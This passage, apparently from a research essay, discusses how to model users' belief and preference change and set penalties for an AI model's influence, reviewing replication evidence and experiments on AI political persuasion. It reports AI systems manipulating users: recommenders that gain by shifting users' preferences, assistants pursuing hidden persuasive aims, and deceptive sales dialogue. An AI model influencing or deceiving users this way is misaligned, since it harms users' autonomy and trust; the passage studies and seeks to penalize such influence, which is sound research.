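As in the mere-exposure rule, $x_t$ is the user's preference vector and $v_t$ is the item, so $x_t \cdot v_t$ is her rating of it. The number $\eta$ sets how fast her preferences change. The symbol $\propto$ means the model rescales the result to length 1 after each step. The user's preferences move towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes.

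Suppose two users repeatedly see the same item. The first starts with a mild liking, rated 0.20, and the second with a mild dislike, rated −0.20. The table compares this rule, with $\eta$ = 0.1, to parallel updating, in which each showing adds 0.01 to every user's rating, and to the mere-exposure rule with $\gamma$ = 0.1.

| Showings | Biased assimilation | Parallel updating | Mere exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
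| 0 | 0.20 and −0.20 | 0.20 and −0.20 | 0.20 and −0.20 |
| 10 | 0.47 and −0.47 | 0.30 and −0.10 | 0.72 and 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.96 and −0.96 | 0.50 and 0.10 | 0.97 and 0.95 |

Under biased assimilation, two people who start out nearly indifferent end up at opposite extremes. Parallel updating leaves the gap between them at 0.40, and mere exposure almost closes it. The choice of rule therefore determines whether the model predicts polarization, even if the designer chooses on plausibility alone.

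The biased-assimilation rule treats a finding about how people rate evidence as a claim about how they change, which the finding doesn't support. Replacing $v_t$ with its opposite changes the sign of both the rating and the item, and the two changes cancel out. The rule therefore predicts that an article for a flat tax and an equally strong one against it would have the same effect on a given reader. It also predicts that Senator Paul's article would lower Democrats' support, but the article raised it.

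Using the rule in a penalty could do harm. After thirty showings, it penalizes the system for moving the second user 0.76 away from the item, whereas parallel updating predicts a move of 0.30 towards it. If the items were political arguments, the system would avoid showing people the other side, because the model would wrongly predict that doing so would strengthen their existing views.

Dean and Morgenstern designed their model for content that people enjoy or dislike, where there is less evidence. The experiment on smells found that repetition did not make unpleasant smells more pleasant, which is evidence against assuming that repetition increases everyone's liking equally. But biased assimilation also requires disliked items to become more disliked with each exposure. A designer could reasonably reduce the exposure effect for disliked items without making it negative.

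For beliefs and political attitudes, parallel updating is the better default. For a belief, the simplest version adds the same amount to everyone's log odds:

$$\text{logit}\,p_{t+1} = \text{logit}\,p_t + s_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the perceived strength of the message, estimated from an experiment and shared by all users, so the update is Bayes' rule with a single likelihood ratio. Equal shifts in log odds can be different shifts in percentage points. With $s_t$ = 0.20, a user at 0.50 moves to 0.55 and a user at 0.10 moves to 0.12. The two versions are hard to tell apart in experiments that compare group averages.

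### How large a motivated term the evidence allows

Motives can enter this rule in two ways, which *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022) calls divergence and desensitization. Divergence means that people with different wishes hold different beliefs after seeing the same evidence. Desensitization means that evidence changes their beliefs less. Thaler's term $\varphi m$ produces divergence, and multiplying $s_t$ by a number below 1 produces desensitization. Coppock's results make a large difference in sensitivity between opposed groups unlikely.

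The next table converts the main results into the factor $M$ from Thaler's rule. In this rule, people's wishes lead them to multiply the likelihood ratio of a welcome message by $M$ and to divide that of an unwelcome one by $M$. The conversions are approximate and do not come from the original papers. They assume that trust averaged 57% in Thaler's experiments, as it did in his first, and that support averaged 50% in Little and Nunnari's.

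| Result | Gap in percentage points | Implied $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| Thaler, first experiment | 9.1 | 1.20 |
| Thaler, replication, original wording | 7.1 | 1.16 |
| Thaler, replication, other questions | 3.5 | 1.07 |
| Little and Nunnari, party known first | at most about 1 | at most 1.02 |
| Little and Nunnari, side to argue known first | 4.7 | 1.10 |

Even the largest value of $M$, 1.2, has little effect when the evidence is strong. It changes a likelihood ratio of 3 to 3.6 if the coffee drinker welcomes the message and to 2.5 if she doesn't. Starting from a probability of 0.50, she ends at 0.78 or 0.71 instead of 0.75.

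The same factor causes serious errors when the evidence is weak. A typical message in Coppock's experiments moves people by about 5 points, which near the middle of the scale corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.22. If wishes multiplied that ratio by 1.2 for people who welcomed the message and divided it by 1.2 for people who didn't, the first group would move by 9.5 points and the second by 0.5. Coppock's groups differed much less than that. A change of 5 points in one group and 3 in the other would imply an $M$ of only 1.04. The discrepancy probably arises because Thaler's messages contained no argument or evidence that could offset the effect of people's wishes.

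The model should therefore not apply the motivated term to every remark. If it did, with $M$ = 1.2, thirty unwelcome remarks that contained no evidence would lower the drinker's belief from 0.50 to 0.004. Thaler suggests avoiding this by letting susceptibility grow with the precision of the evidence, up to a fixed maximum. It is simpler to apply the term once per claim.

A designer can reasonably start with $M$ = 1, so that wishes have no effect, and then check whether the penalty changes much with $M$ = 1.04 for arguments on partisan topics and $M$ = 1.2 for bare assertions about them. None of these experiments measured wishes about coffee or other products. Thaler reports from related work that, outside politics, people's wish for the world to be a good place had a negligible effect on their beliefs about it. But people did show motivated reasoning about their own performance, and in the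 replication they trusted flattering messages 8 points more than unflattering ones. An assistant that gives feedback on a user's work may therefore need a motivated term even for nonpolitical topics.

A user model should treat it as a separate case when an assistant asks its user to defend a position, as in debate practice or when drafting a speech. In Little and Nunnari's second study, most of the effect of arguing appeared even when people learned their side last. A model with only the motivated-reasoning term would miss that part of the effect.

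## What replication establishes and whether it carries over to AI systems

Most of the terms in the models so far come from experiments that other researchers have tried to repeat. Researchers usually describe these attempts as successes or failures, but an impact penalty depends on the size of the effect. Suppose one experiment finds that a month of mentions raises people's rating of a brand by 0.6 points, and a much larger experiment then finds a rise of 0.1, clearly above zero. Many researchers would call this a successful replication because both effects are positive, but with $\lambda$ = 0.5, the penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.05.

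People use the word "replication" for at least four different findings. The next table illustrates them with effects from earlier sections. (A moderator is anything that makes an effect larger or smaller, such as how much a person enjoys thinking.)

| What has to recur | Example | Use in a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The sign of the effect | Repetition increased liking in Zajonc's experiments and again in Van Dessel and colleagues' | Whether the model needs the term |
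| The size of the effect | The newer effect was only about a tenth as large | How large the term should be |
| The moderators | Strong arguments beat weak ones again in Many Labs 3, but need for cognition made no difference | For whom the term should change |
| The size in a new setting | Nobody has measured mere exposure over a month of talking to an assistant | Whether the figure applies to the actual system |

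### How often findings hold up

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) gives the best current base rates. Researchers tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Every claim was a positive result, and most of the new studies were almost certain to detect an effect of the original size. The new result was significant and in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% if each paper counts once, because some papers contributed several claims. Another 8.8% of claims produced a significant result in the opposite direction.

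The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. This corresponds to a fall in $d$ from about 0.52 to 0.20, or from 0.77 to 0.30 points on a rating scale with a standard deviation of 1.5.

The researchers applied 13 measures of success, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The most generous measure pools the old and new data, so the original result counts as evidence for itself. The strictest requires the original estimate to fall inside the replication's confidence interval. The strictest measure is closer to what we need for setting a penalty because it compares effect sizes, although it can also count a replication with a larger effect as a failure.

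These rates are a reasonable starting point for judging a finding that rests on one study. They are much less informative about the effect of repetition on perceived truth, which is based on 182 studies. Some shrinkage in effect sizes was also inevitable because the project selected only positive results, which tend to include overestimates due to chance.

Well-known findings in social psychology have often failed to replicate. Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, reviewed 36 projects in which many laboratories repeated the same study. Only four found a significant effect in the original direction, and only one found an effect of similar size. The reviewers suspect that many participants were not engaged. Projects often discarded 20% to 40% of their data. In some, the manipulation failed, so the project did not test the original hypothesis.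 This happens, for example, when a procedure meant to make people sad leaves them no sadder than the control group.

That is a fair defence of a theory, but it helps a designer less. Someone who half-reads an assistant's message while making breakfast may be no more engaged than a student in a hurried laboratory session. If an effect appears only when people are absorbed in what they are doing, a user model should not assume it in much of ordinary use.

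### Whether better procedures rescue failed effects

Another common defence is that the replicators got the procedure wrong. No replication is exact, and somebody has to decide which differences matter. For instance, a researcher who repeats a 2009 American study that used Barack Obama as an example must now decide whether to keep Obama or replace him with the current president or the leader of the participants' own country.

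Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, tested this defence on the studies where it seemed most likely to hold. An earlier project had repeated 100 psychology studies, and in 11 cases the original researchers had objected to the new design before anyone collected data. Only one of the 11 replications succeeded. Ebersole and colleagues revised the procedures for ten of the 11 and sent them to experts for formal review. Several laboratories then ran both the revised and unrevised versions, with a median of about 1,280 participants per study.

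The revised procedures did not bring the effects back, as they should have if poor design had caused the failures. The unrevised procedures did not work either, so small samples alone do not explain the earlier failures. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised procedures and 0.04 with the unrevised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. When Ebersole and colleagues combined all the evidence, including the original studies, none of the ten effects was larger than 0.15.

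Ten studies can't show that procedure never matters, but plausible explanations for failed replications have been unreliable. A designer who wants to keep an effect in a user model after a large failed replication should therefore have data showing that a better procedure restores it.

### Cognitive dissonance and conditioning without awareness

Two other well-known effects could be useful in a user model. The first is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions conflict. Leon Festinger, who introduced the idea in the 1950s, proposed that people sometimes change their attitudes to reduce this discomfort. It could matter when an assistant helps someone write a speech for a position she rejects. A simple rule for the change in her attitude towards that position would be

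$$\Delta a = w + \kappa\,c$$

where $w$ is the effect of writing the speech, $c$ is 1 if she felt free to refuse and 0 if she didn't, and $\kappa$ is the extra effect of having a choice. The theory predicts that $\kappa$ is positive. Someone who had to write the speech can blame the instructions, but someone who agreed to write it has to explain her own behaviour.

In a 1983 experiment with 30 students, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found that students who chose to write an essay supporting a campus alcohol ban changed their attitudes more than students who had no choice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a new version of the experiment by 39 laboratories in 19 countries. At most sites, students wrote in favour of higher tuition fees, with or without a choice, while a control group wrote about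 something neutral. Writing for higher fees made students less opposed to them ($w$ was above zero), but having a choice made no significant difference ($\kappa$ was not distinguishable from zero).

The laboratories recruited 4,898 people, and the main analysis included 3,822. With about 1,270 people per condition, a study has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as $d$ = 0.11. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), who took part in the project, examined 104 studies that used this method. The studies other than their own averaged 17 people per condition, and none was preregistered. A study of that size can reliably detect only effects of about $d$ = 1 or larger.

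The most serious objection from defenders of the theory came from Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who pointed out that students in the "no choice" group rated their freedom at the middle of the scale on average, so they may have felt dissonance too. A weak contrast between the groups makes a small effect easier to miss. But the instructions did change how free students felt, and Sleegers and colleagues found nine earlier studies in which the "no choice" group had felt even freer. All nine had been reported as support for the theory.

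Another group reanalysed the data and found that, among students who wrote for higher fees, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more. That fits the theory, but the students' sense of freedom was not randomly assigned. Students with strong opinions might both feel less free when they have to argue against them and resist changing their minds, which would produce the same correlation.

The defenders also suggested that students might have blamed their discomfort on the COVID-19 pandemic, or that a short task before the essay had weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues reply that if the pandemic had hidden the effect of dissonance, it should also have hidden the effect of writing the essay. They add that in everyday life people have nearly always just been doing something else, so an effect that a short task can remove would seldom appear there.

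For now, a designer should keep $w$ and set $\kappa$ to zero. This choice fits Little and Nunnari's finding that having to argue for a proposal makes people more favourable to it. The finding doesn't establish that dissonance is the cause, since the students may have persuaded themselves with their own arguments.

The second candidate is evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like or dislike something because it appears alongside things they already like or dislike. An assistant might show a coffee brand next to pictures of happy families. If this worked without the user's awareness, she couldn't correct for it, and a designer would have good reason to penalize it heavily.

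In 2001, Michael Olson and Russell Fazio reported such an effect with the surveillance task, in which people watch a stream of images for a target while other images appear paired with something pleasant or unpleasant. *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task* describes a preregistered replication with 1,478 adults. It found a small effect when "aware" participants were excluded by the original criterion, but no effect under three other criteria for awareness. The study therefore replicated by its original standard, but the claim that matters for the penalty did not hold up, because the effect may have come from people who noticed the pairs and were not excluded. The replication leaves open whether pairing works on people who notice it.

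### Why moderators rarely make predictions precise

When an effect varies between settings, the obvious remedy is to find out what it depends on and add that to the model. A 2021 review, cited earlier for finding that message features have unreliable effects, tested how much this helps. It reanalysed 30 meta-analyses of message choices, such as telling a story or giving statistics, stressing gains or losses, and using strong or weak arguments, which together covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 people.

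The median of the average effects was a correlation of 0.10, or about $d$ = 0.20. The 95% prediction intervals ran from −0.17 to 0.37 on average, and 28 of the 30 included both positive and negative values, so the form that usually persuades better could easily persuade worse in the next study. These figures compare one message with another rather than with no message, but they show that a designer can't confidently set a higher penalty for a story than for a statistic.

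Adding moderators hardly improved prediction. When the reviewers looked at one moderator at a time, 97% of the prediction intervals still included both positive and negative values, and with two moderators 99% did. Even choosing the moderator that gave the narrowest interval for each kind of message reduced the median width only from 0.52 to 0.40.

A short calculation shows why. An interval from −0.17 to 0.37 implies that true effects vary around 0.10 with a standard deviation $\tau$ of roughly 0.135. Suppose a moderator divides settings into two equal groups whose average effects are $\delta$ above and $\delta$ below the overall average. The standard deviation left within each group is

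$$\tau_{\text{within}} = \sqrt{\tau^2 - \delta^2}$$

In the review, even the most favourable level of a moderator typically raised the average by only 0.06. With $\delta$ = 0.06, $\tau$ falls from 0.135 to 0.121. The interval then runs from about −0.08 to 0.40 for the group with the larger effect and from −0.20 to 0.28 for the other. A moderator of this size, though real and useful, narrows the intervals by only a tenth. Few moderators are strong enough to halve them, because $\delta$ would have to be about 0.117, with the message form working well in one group (0.22) and not at all in the other (−0.02).

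Much of the remaining variation may come from the messages. Most experiments use a single story to represent all stories, which the reviewers compare to studying sex differences with one man and one woman. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing many messages of each kind. Better moderators may also exist, since the reviewers could use only those that earlier meta-analyses had recorded.

This variation also affects how to interpret a failed replication. If true effects are normally distributed with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.135, the true effect is negative in nearly a quarter of settings. Two careful studies can then find opposite results, each correct for its own setting.

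### What makes an AI's arguments persuasive

Large experiments with conversational AI can now test some of the theories in a setting closer to the one a designer cares about. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 language models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Each model received one of eight persuasion strategies at random. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the effects below are differences from a control group.

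Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which bases the argument on the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which invites people to reflect on their experiences, both did worse than that basic instruction, despite good support in earlier research. Across strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion.

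When a persuader who makes more claims is more persuasive, people may be weighing the arguments, as in the central route of the elaboration likelihood model. They may also be treating the number of claims as a cue that the case is strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides relevant evidence. It compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in conversations with 6,923 people. Across 13 conditions, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variance in persuasion. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

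The elaboration likelihood model defines a strong argument by the thoughts it evokes, so a false claim can count as strong if it seems true and evokes favourable thoughts. A Bayesian who couldn't tell true claims from false ones would also respond to both kinds. More claims also give a listener more chances to hear the one that matters to her. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to vary the number and the strength of the claims separately and measure how much people thought about them.

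The figure of 0.30 points per claim is also a poor constant for a user model. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers limited one AI to short messages at human speed, which cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its effect by 4.2 points. That is a drop of about 0.17 points for each claim removed, and part of the drop may come from the change in message length or speed. With these limits, the AI was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

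The advantage of factual prompts doesn't always carry over to other models either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same information prompt in experiments with 19,145 people. In the first experiment, the prompt made no clear difference overall. It increased the persuasive effect of Claude Sonnet 4 from 18.5 to 19.2 percentage points but reduced that of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7. A designer who treated "uses facts" as a moderator that always increases persuasion would have predicted the wrong direction for GPT-4.1.

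Facts may also change attitudes more effectively than behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions. Giving information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Across strategies, effects on attitudes and signing were not significantly correlated. Eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but a penalty on attitude change alone could still miss some of an assistant's influence on what people do.

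### More thinking and longer-lasting change

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tried to vary elaboration directly in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 argued about immigration or about teachers expressing political views in class. Some people read a single message, while others had a six-turn conversation, which should have made them think more. All versions moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and conversation had no clear advantage.

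This is weaker evidence against the elaboration likelihood model than it may seem, because the model predicts that thinking makes argument quality matter more, so extra thought about a mediocre argument needn't increase persuasion. The result does conflict with the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which a conversation with GPT-4o persuaded people by 2.9 points more than a single message. Argyle and colleagues designed their studies to detect a difference of 2 points, so the advantage of conversation seems to depend on the topic, the model or the kind of conversation.

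The theory's claim that attitude changes last longer when they come from careful thought has also had a first test. The 2026 study of expert persuaders questioned people again five to ten months later, usually about ten. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's long, fast messages may have left people less time to think critically. If so, the theory predicts that the AI's effect would fade faster, but the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%. However, the interval for the humans' remaining effect runs from −1.1 to 1.9 points, so they could have kept anything from none of their effect to about a quarter. The comparison is therefore too imprecise to be strong evidence against the theory.

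The figures are more useful for showing how the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but the observed figure was 14%. The studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then slowly, as in the research on repeated statements.

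### Labels and personal tailoring

If people use the source as a cue, knowing that an AI wrote a message might change how much it persuades them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies. They told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Support for the policy rose by 9.74 points on average. The increase was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label (interval for the difference −2.89 to 0.80), and practically the same with the AI label as with no label.

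The researchers chose unfamiliar policies, where Kumkale and colleagues' meta-analysis suggests that a source should matter most. The result is still compatible with that research. Both labels described the author as an expert, and in the meta-analysis, messages from credible sources were no more persuasive than messages with no source. The experiment shows that most people don't treat the label "AI" in itself as a sign of low credibility, but not what would happen if users distrusted the assistant or knew that a coffee company was paying for its remarks.

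In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. Age was one of five characteristics tested, so this result needs a replication before anyone builds it into a user model. Until then, a designer has no good reason to lower a penalty because the assistant discloses that it is an AI.

Tailoring a message to its reader should help if different people respond to different arguments. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* points out that researchers dispute this assumption. Coppock found that groups respond to the same argument by similar amounts, which is one reason to doubt it. The 2025 experiments tried three ways of personalizing an AI's arguments, using people's initial opinions, their reasons, and facts such as age and party. On average, personalization added 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and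 no method added more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for tailored messages.

Other studies seem more favourable to tailoring, but some measured people's opinions of the message rather than changes in their attitudes. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. However, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that people can think better of a message without changing their attitude to what it says. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes research in which personalization looked like the most effective strategy in a post hoc analysis, but not when compared with a group that received impersonal answers. The results may differ because an AI personalizes more when the other person is open and talkative, and such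 people may be easier to persuade anyway.

A user model can therefore leave out this kind of tailoring without much error, since 0.43 points is about a twentieth of a typical effect in those experiments. But an assistant that has talked to someone every morning for a year knows far more than her age, party and opinion on one issue, and these experiments did not test what it could do with that knowledge.

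The assistant's version matters more. In the 2025 experiments, the August 2024 release of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points and the March 2025 release by 11.8, although the two were probably about the same size and differed mainly in their later training. The effect can therefore be more than a third larger in a later release, even if the users, issues and instructions stay the same.

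## Setting the size of a penalty from uncertain effects

Despite these uncertainties, a designer still has to decide how heavily to penalize an assistant for each change it might cause. Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender with a penalty for changing users' preferences. They simulated the users, so they could compare the estimates used in the penalty with the true values.

### A penalty tested on simulated users

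In the simulation, a user's preference is a direction on a circle, and so is each item. The closer the two directions are, the more the user enjoys the item, and her enjoyment ranges from −1 when they are opposite to 1 when they match perfectly. At each step the recommender offers a mix of items, and the user picks one she probably likes.

The users' tastes change according to a theory of chosen preferences that the economist Douglas Bernheim and colleagues published in 2021. In this theory, people drift towards preferences that suit what they expect to be offered. When a simulated user considers a new preference, she gives a weight of 0.1 to how much she would enjoy her future choices with that preference and 0.9 to how good those choices look to her now. She also exaggerates how common the more common topics will be. If 60% of today's videos are about coffee and 40% are about jazz, she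 expects 77% to be about coffee in future.

Users start near 130 degrees. They choose more predictably around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender can please them more reliably there, especially at 270. A system rewarded for long-term enjoyment therefore gains by moving users to 270 degrees, an incentive that Carroll and colleagues built in deliberately.

They used two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is what her preferences would have become if the recommender had chosen at random. Ideally, they would have used the preferences of someone who could see everything on offer and choose freely, and random recommendations were their approximation. For either baseline, the distance is

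$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[v_t \cdot x_t - v_t \cdot x_t^{\text{base}}\big]$$

where $v_t$ is the item the user picks, $x_t$ is her preference and $x_t^{\text{base}}$ is her preference in the baseline. This measures how much more she enjoys her items than she would have with the baseline preferences, which is not the same as how far her preferences have moved. Take the jazz fan whose tastes moved from (0, 1) to (0.65, 0.35). If the system now shows her coffee, the distance for that step is 0.65. If it shows her jazz, the distance is −0.65, so the system earns a credit although her tastes have changed just as much.

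Subtracting a third of each distance from the user's enjoyment gives, apart from a constant factor, the objective that Carroll and colleagues used:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[v_t \cdot x_t + v_t \cdot x_0 + v_t \cdot x_t^{\text{rand}}\big]$$

The recommender has to find items that would please the user as she is now, as she was at the start, and as she would be after random recommendations. The next table shows the results when the designer knows exactly how users change. The short-sighted systems maximize only the next step's reward.

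| Recommender | Enjoyment with present preferences | With initial preferences | With random-baseline preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty produced the most enjoyment, but its users ended up with items they would earlier have been indifferent to. The penalty cut enjoyment by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, and raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalized system was trained to maximize that sum, so the rise isn't independent evidence that users were better off.

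A real designer doesn't know how users change, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the changes from 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. They used the network to estimate the sums and to train new recommenders.

| Recommender (long-term) | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true users, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on the true users, penalty | 16.05 | 14.87 |
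| Trained on the learned model, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on the learned model, penalty | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The learned model correctly ranked both penalized recommenders above both unpenalized ones, but it put the two penalized ones in the wrong order. It also rated the unpenalized ones much too highly, and for the first pair it estimated a gap of 6.0 when the true gap was 9.7. The largest error for the first recommender was in the term that depends on the random baseline, which nobody can observe. The model estimated 2.05 for that term, and the true value was −1.09.

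### Learned and hand-built dynamics

Carroll and colleagues present learning users' dynamics as an improvement on earlier simulations, in which researchers wrote them by hand. Their method still assumes one rule, about how preferences produce choices. A designer can partly check that rule, because choices are observable and a wrong rule made the model worse at predicting them in the paper's tests.

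The simulation was a favourable test, though, because preferences had a single dimension and half the data came from a recommender that behaved almost like the random baseline. Carroll and colleagues expect real preferences to depend on beliefs about the world as well, which could require much more data. Different preferences can also lead to the same choices, so a model might predict clicks well and still be wrong about preferences.

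Curmei and colleagues object that Carroll and colleagues never discuss whether Bernheim's theory applies to people using a recommender. Carroll and colleagues use the theory only to simulate test users, and their learned model doesn't rely on it. The objection still matters because a penalty that works on one kind of simulated user may fail on another. Under the mere-exposure rule, for example, random recommendations leave a user with almost no tastes. Every item then scores about zero under the random-baseline preferences, so that part of the objective doesn't help the recommender choose between items. A designer who plans to deploy a learned model could still use hand-built models to test the penalty on several kinds of user.

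Hand-built rules are most useful when data are scarce. Suppose the assistant in the records repeated a claim at most three times, and a new assistant would repeat a claim thirty times. The records do little to constrain a flexible model's prediction for thirty repetitions. A rule with a ceiling predicts that belief will level off, and the designer can take the rule's two or three parameters from published experiments.

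The two approaches can also be combined. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, fitted Grether's two-weight rule to judges' verdicts in 56,623 historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They then instructed language models to update their beliefs with each judge's weights. With the stronger models, this matched the real verdicts roughly 4.7% to 9.1% more often than describing the judge as a character did. The equation determines how beliefs change, the weights come from the data, and the language model estimates the strength of each new piece of evidence, which no equation can do by itself.

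Such simulators are still imprecise. Cheng and colleagues also trained three small language models to follow updating equations. With unfamiliar parameter values, the models' probabilities were off by 0.17 to 0.23 on average, measured against the equations' answers rather than real people's. A typical message in Coppock's experiments moved people by about 0.05, so a simulator with errors this large would be far too noisy to set the penalty for a single message.

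### Penalties on belief change in language models

For beliefs, a designer can sometimes use the truth as a baseline. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained a language model to play someone selling a house, with a penalty for misleading the buyer. They measured how much further the buyer's beliefs were from the truth after the conversation than before it, and divided this by the number of messages from the seller. Suppose one remark raises the drinker's belief that the coffee is low in acid from 0.5 to 0.8. This measure is 0.3 if the belief is false and −0.3 if it is true. The plain distance from her earlier belief is 0.3 in both cases.

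The trained seller scored 0.11 on this measure, compared with 0.49 for a standard instruction-tuned model of the same size. Its score on the selling task was also about a quarter lower (0.40 against 0.53). When 20 people rated 60 conversations for deception, their ratings correlated at 0.79 with the truth-based measure and at 0.74 with the plain change in belief. The truth-based measure suits a penalty better, but it works only when the designer knows the truth, and it can't be used for attitudes.

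The buyer in that experiment was also a language model. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a system that rewards a persuader for changing a simulated listener's beliefs, and notes that the reward is only as faithful as the listener's calibration. The paper also suggests asking the simulated listener how much pressure it feels and using the answer as a penalty.

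Predicting changes in real people is harder. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people talked to GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. In some conversations the assistant had a hidden aim. Four language models read each conversation and predicted the second rating. When the models had no personal information about the users, the changes they predicted correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46.

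The typical error was 20 to 22 points, and the actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so even the best model did only slightly better than someone who predicted the average change for everybody. Part of the error is unavoidable, because people don't place a slider in the same spot twice. Giving the models each user's age, personality and other details did not consistently help.

Shen and colleagues also tried existing prompts for detecting manipulation, and nearly all the resulting scores were unrelated to how much people's beliefs changed. Penalizing manipulative language therefore can't replace penalizing influence, though a designer may want to do both.

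### A worked penalty for a repeated claim

Suppose an assistant repeats a claim that its users have seen once before. In the meta-analysis of repetition and perceived truth, the average effect is 0.37 standard deviations, and true effects vary between settings with a standard deviation of 0.45. Let $X$ be the effect in the designer's setting, and treat it as a draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu = 0.37$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.45$.

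If the penalty is proportional to the rise in belief, and a fall earns an equal credit, only the mean matters. If it depends on the size of the change in either direction, the designer needs the expected absolute value:

$$\mathbb{E}|X| = \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2} + \mu\,\big(1 - 2\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)\big) \approx 0.47$$

Here $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The result is larger than 0.37 because, under these assumptions, repetition lowers belief in about a fifth of settings, and those decreases now add to the penalty instead of cancelling part of it.

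A designer who thinks that one large change is worse than several small ones might square the change. The expected square is

$$\mathbb{E}[X^2] = \mu^2 + \sigma^2 = 0.137 + 0.203 \approx 0.34$$

which is 2.5 times the figure from the mean alone.

| Penalty with $\lambda$ = 0.5 | From the mean alone | Including the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Signed change | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Absolute change | 0.19 | 0.24 |
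| Squared change | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The spread of 0.45 is variation between studies, not between users. All users of the assistant share the same setting. If the average effect in that setting is 0.80 instead of 0.37, the penalty is too low for the user base as a whole, and even a million users would not average out the error.

Users also differ from one another. In the Truth Effect Database, the standard deviation between people was about 1.25 times the average effect. If that ratio held here, the standard deviation between users would be 0.46, and the expected squared change would rise to 0.55, four times the figure from the mean alone. This is only a rough guide, because the database uses a different scale.

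About 60% of the squared penalty in the table comes from not knowing the effect in this setting, and the designer can reduce that part by measuring the effect there. Suppose an experiment with 200 people in each of two groups finds an effect of 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.10. Weighting the experiment and the literature by their precision gives an estimate of 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the expected squared change drops from 0.34 to 0.02. The experiment gets about twenty times as much weight as the 182 published studies because those studies mainly describe what happens in an average setting.

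### What an exact penalty assumes

That calculation covers one repetition of one claim. To charge the assistant exactly 0.30 for a month of mentions, as in the first coffee example, a designer has to accept five claims:

1. Mentions of this kind change people.
2. The size of the change is known, and so is the way it grows with more mentions and fades afterwards.
3. The effect is about the same size in the assistant's own users as in the experiments.
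4. The effects of different influences add up.
5. The baseline shows how the user would have changed anyway, and it is a fair standard for judging the assistant.

There is good evidence that repetition affects people, at least in how true they think a claim is. This justifies including a term for repetition in the model, but it doesn't justify any particular value for that term.

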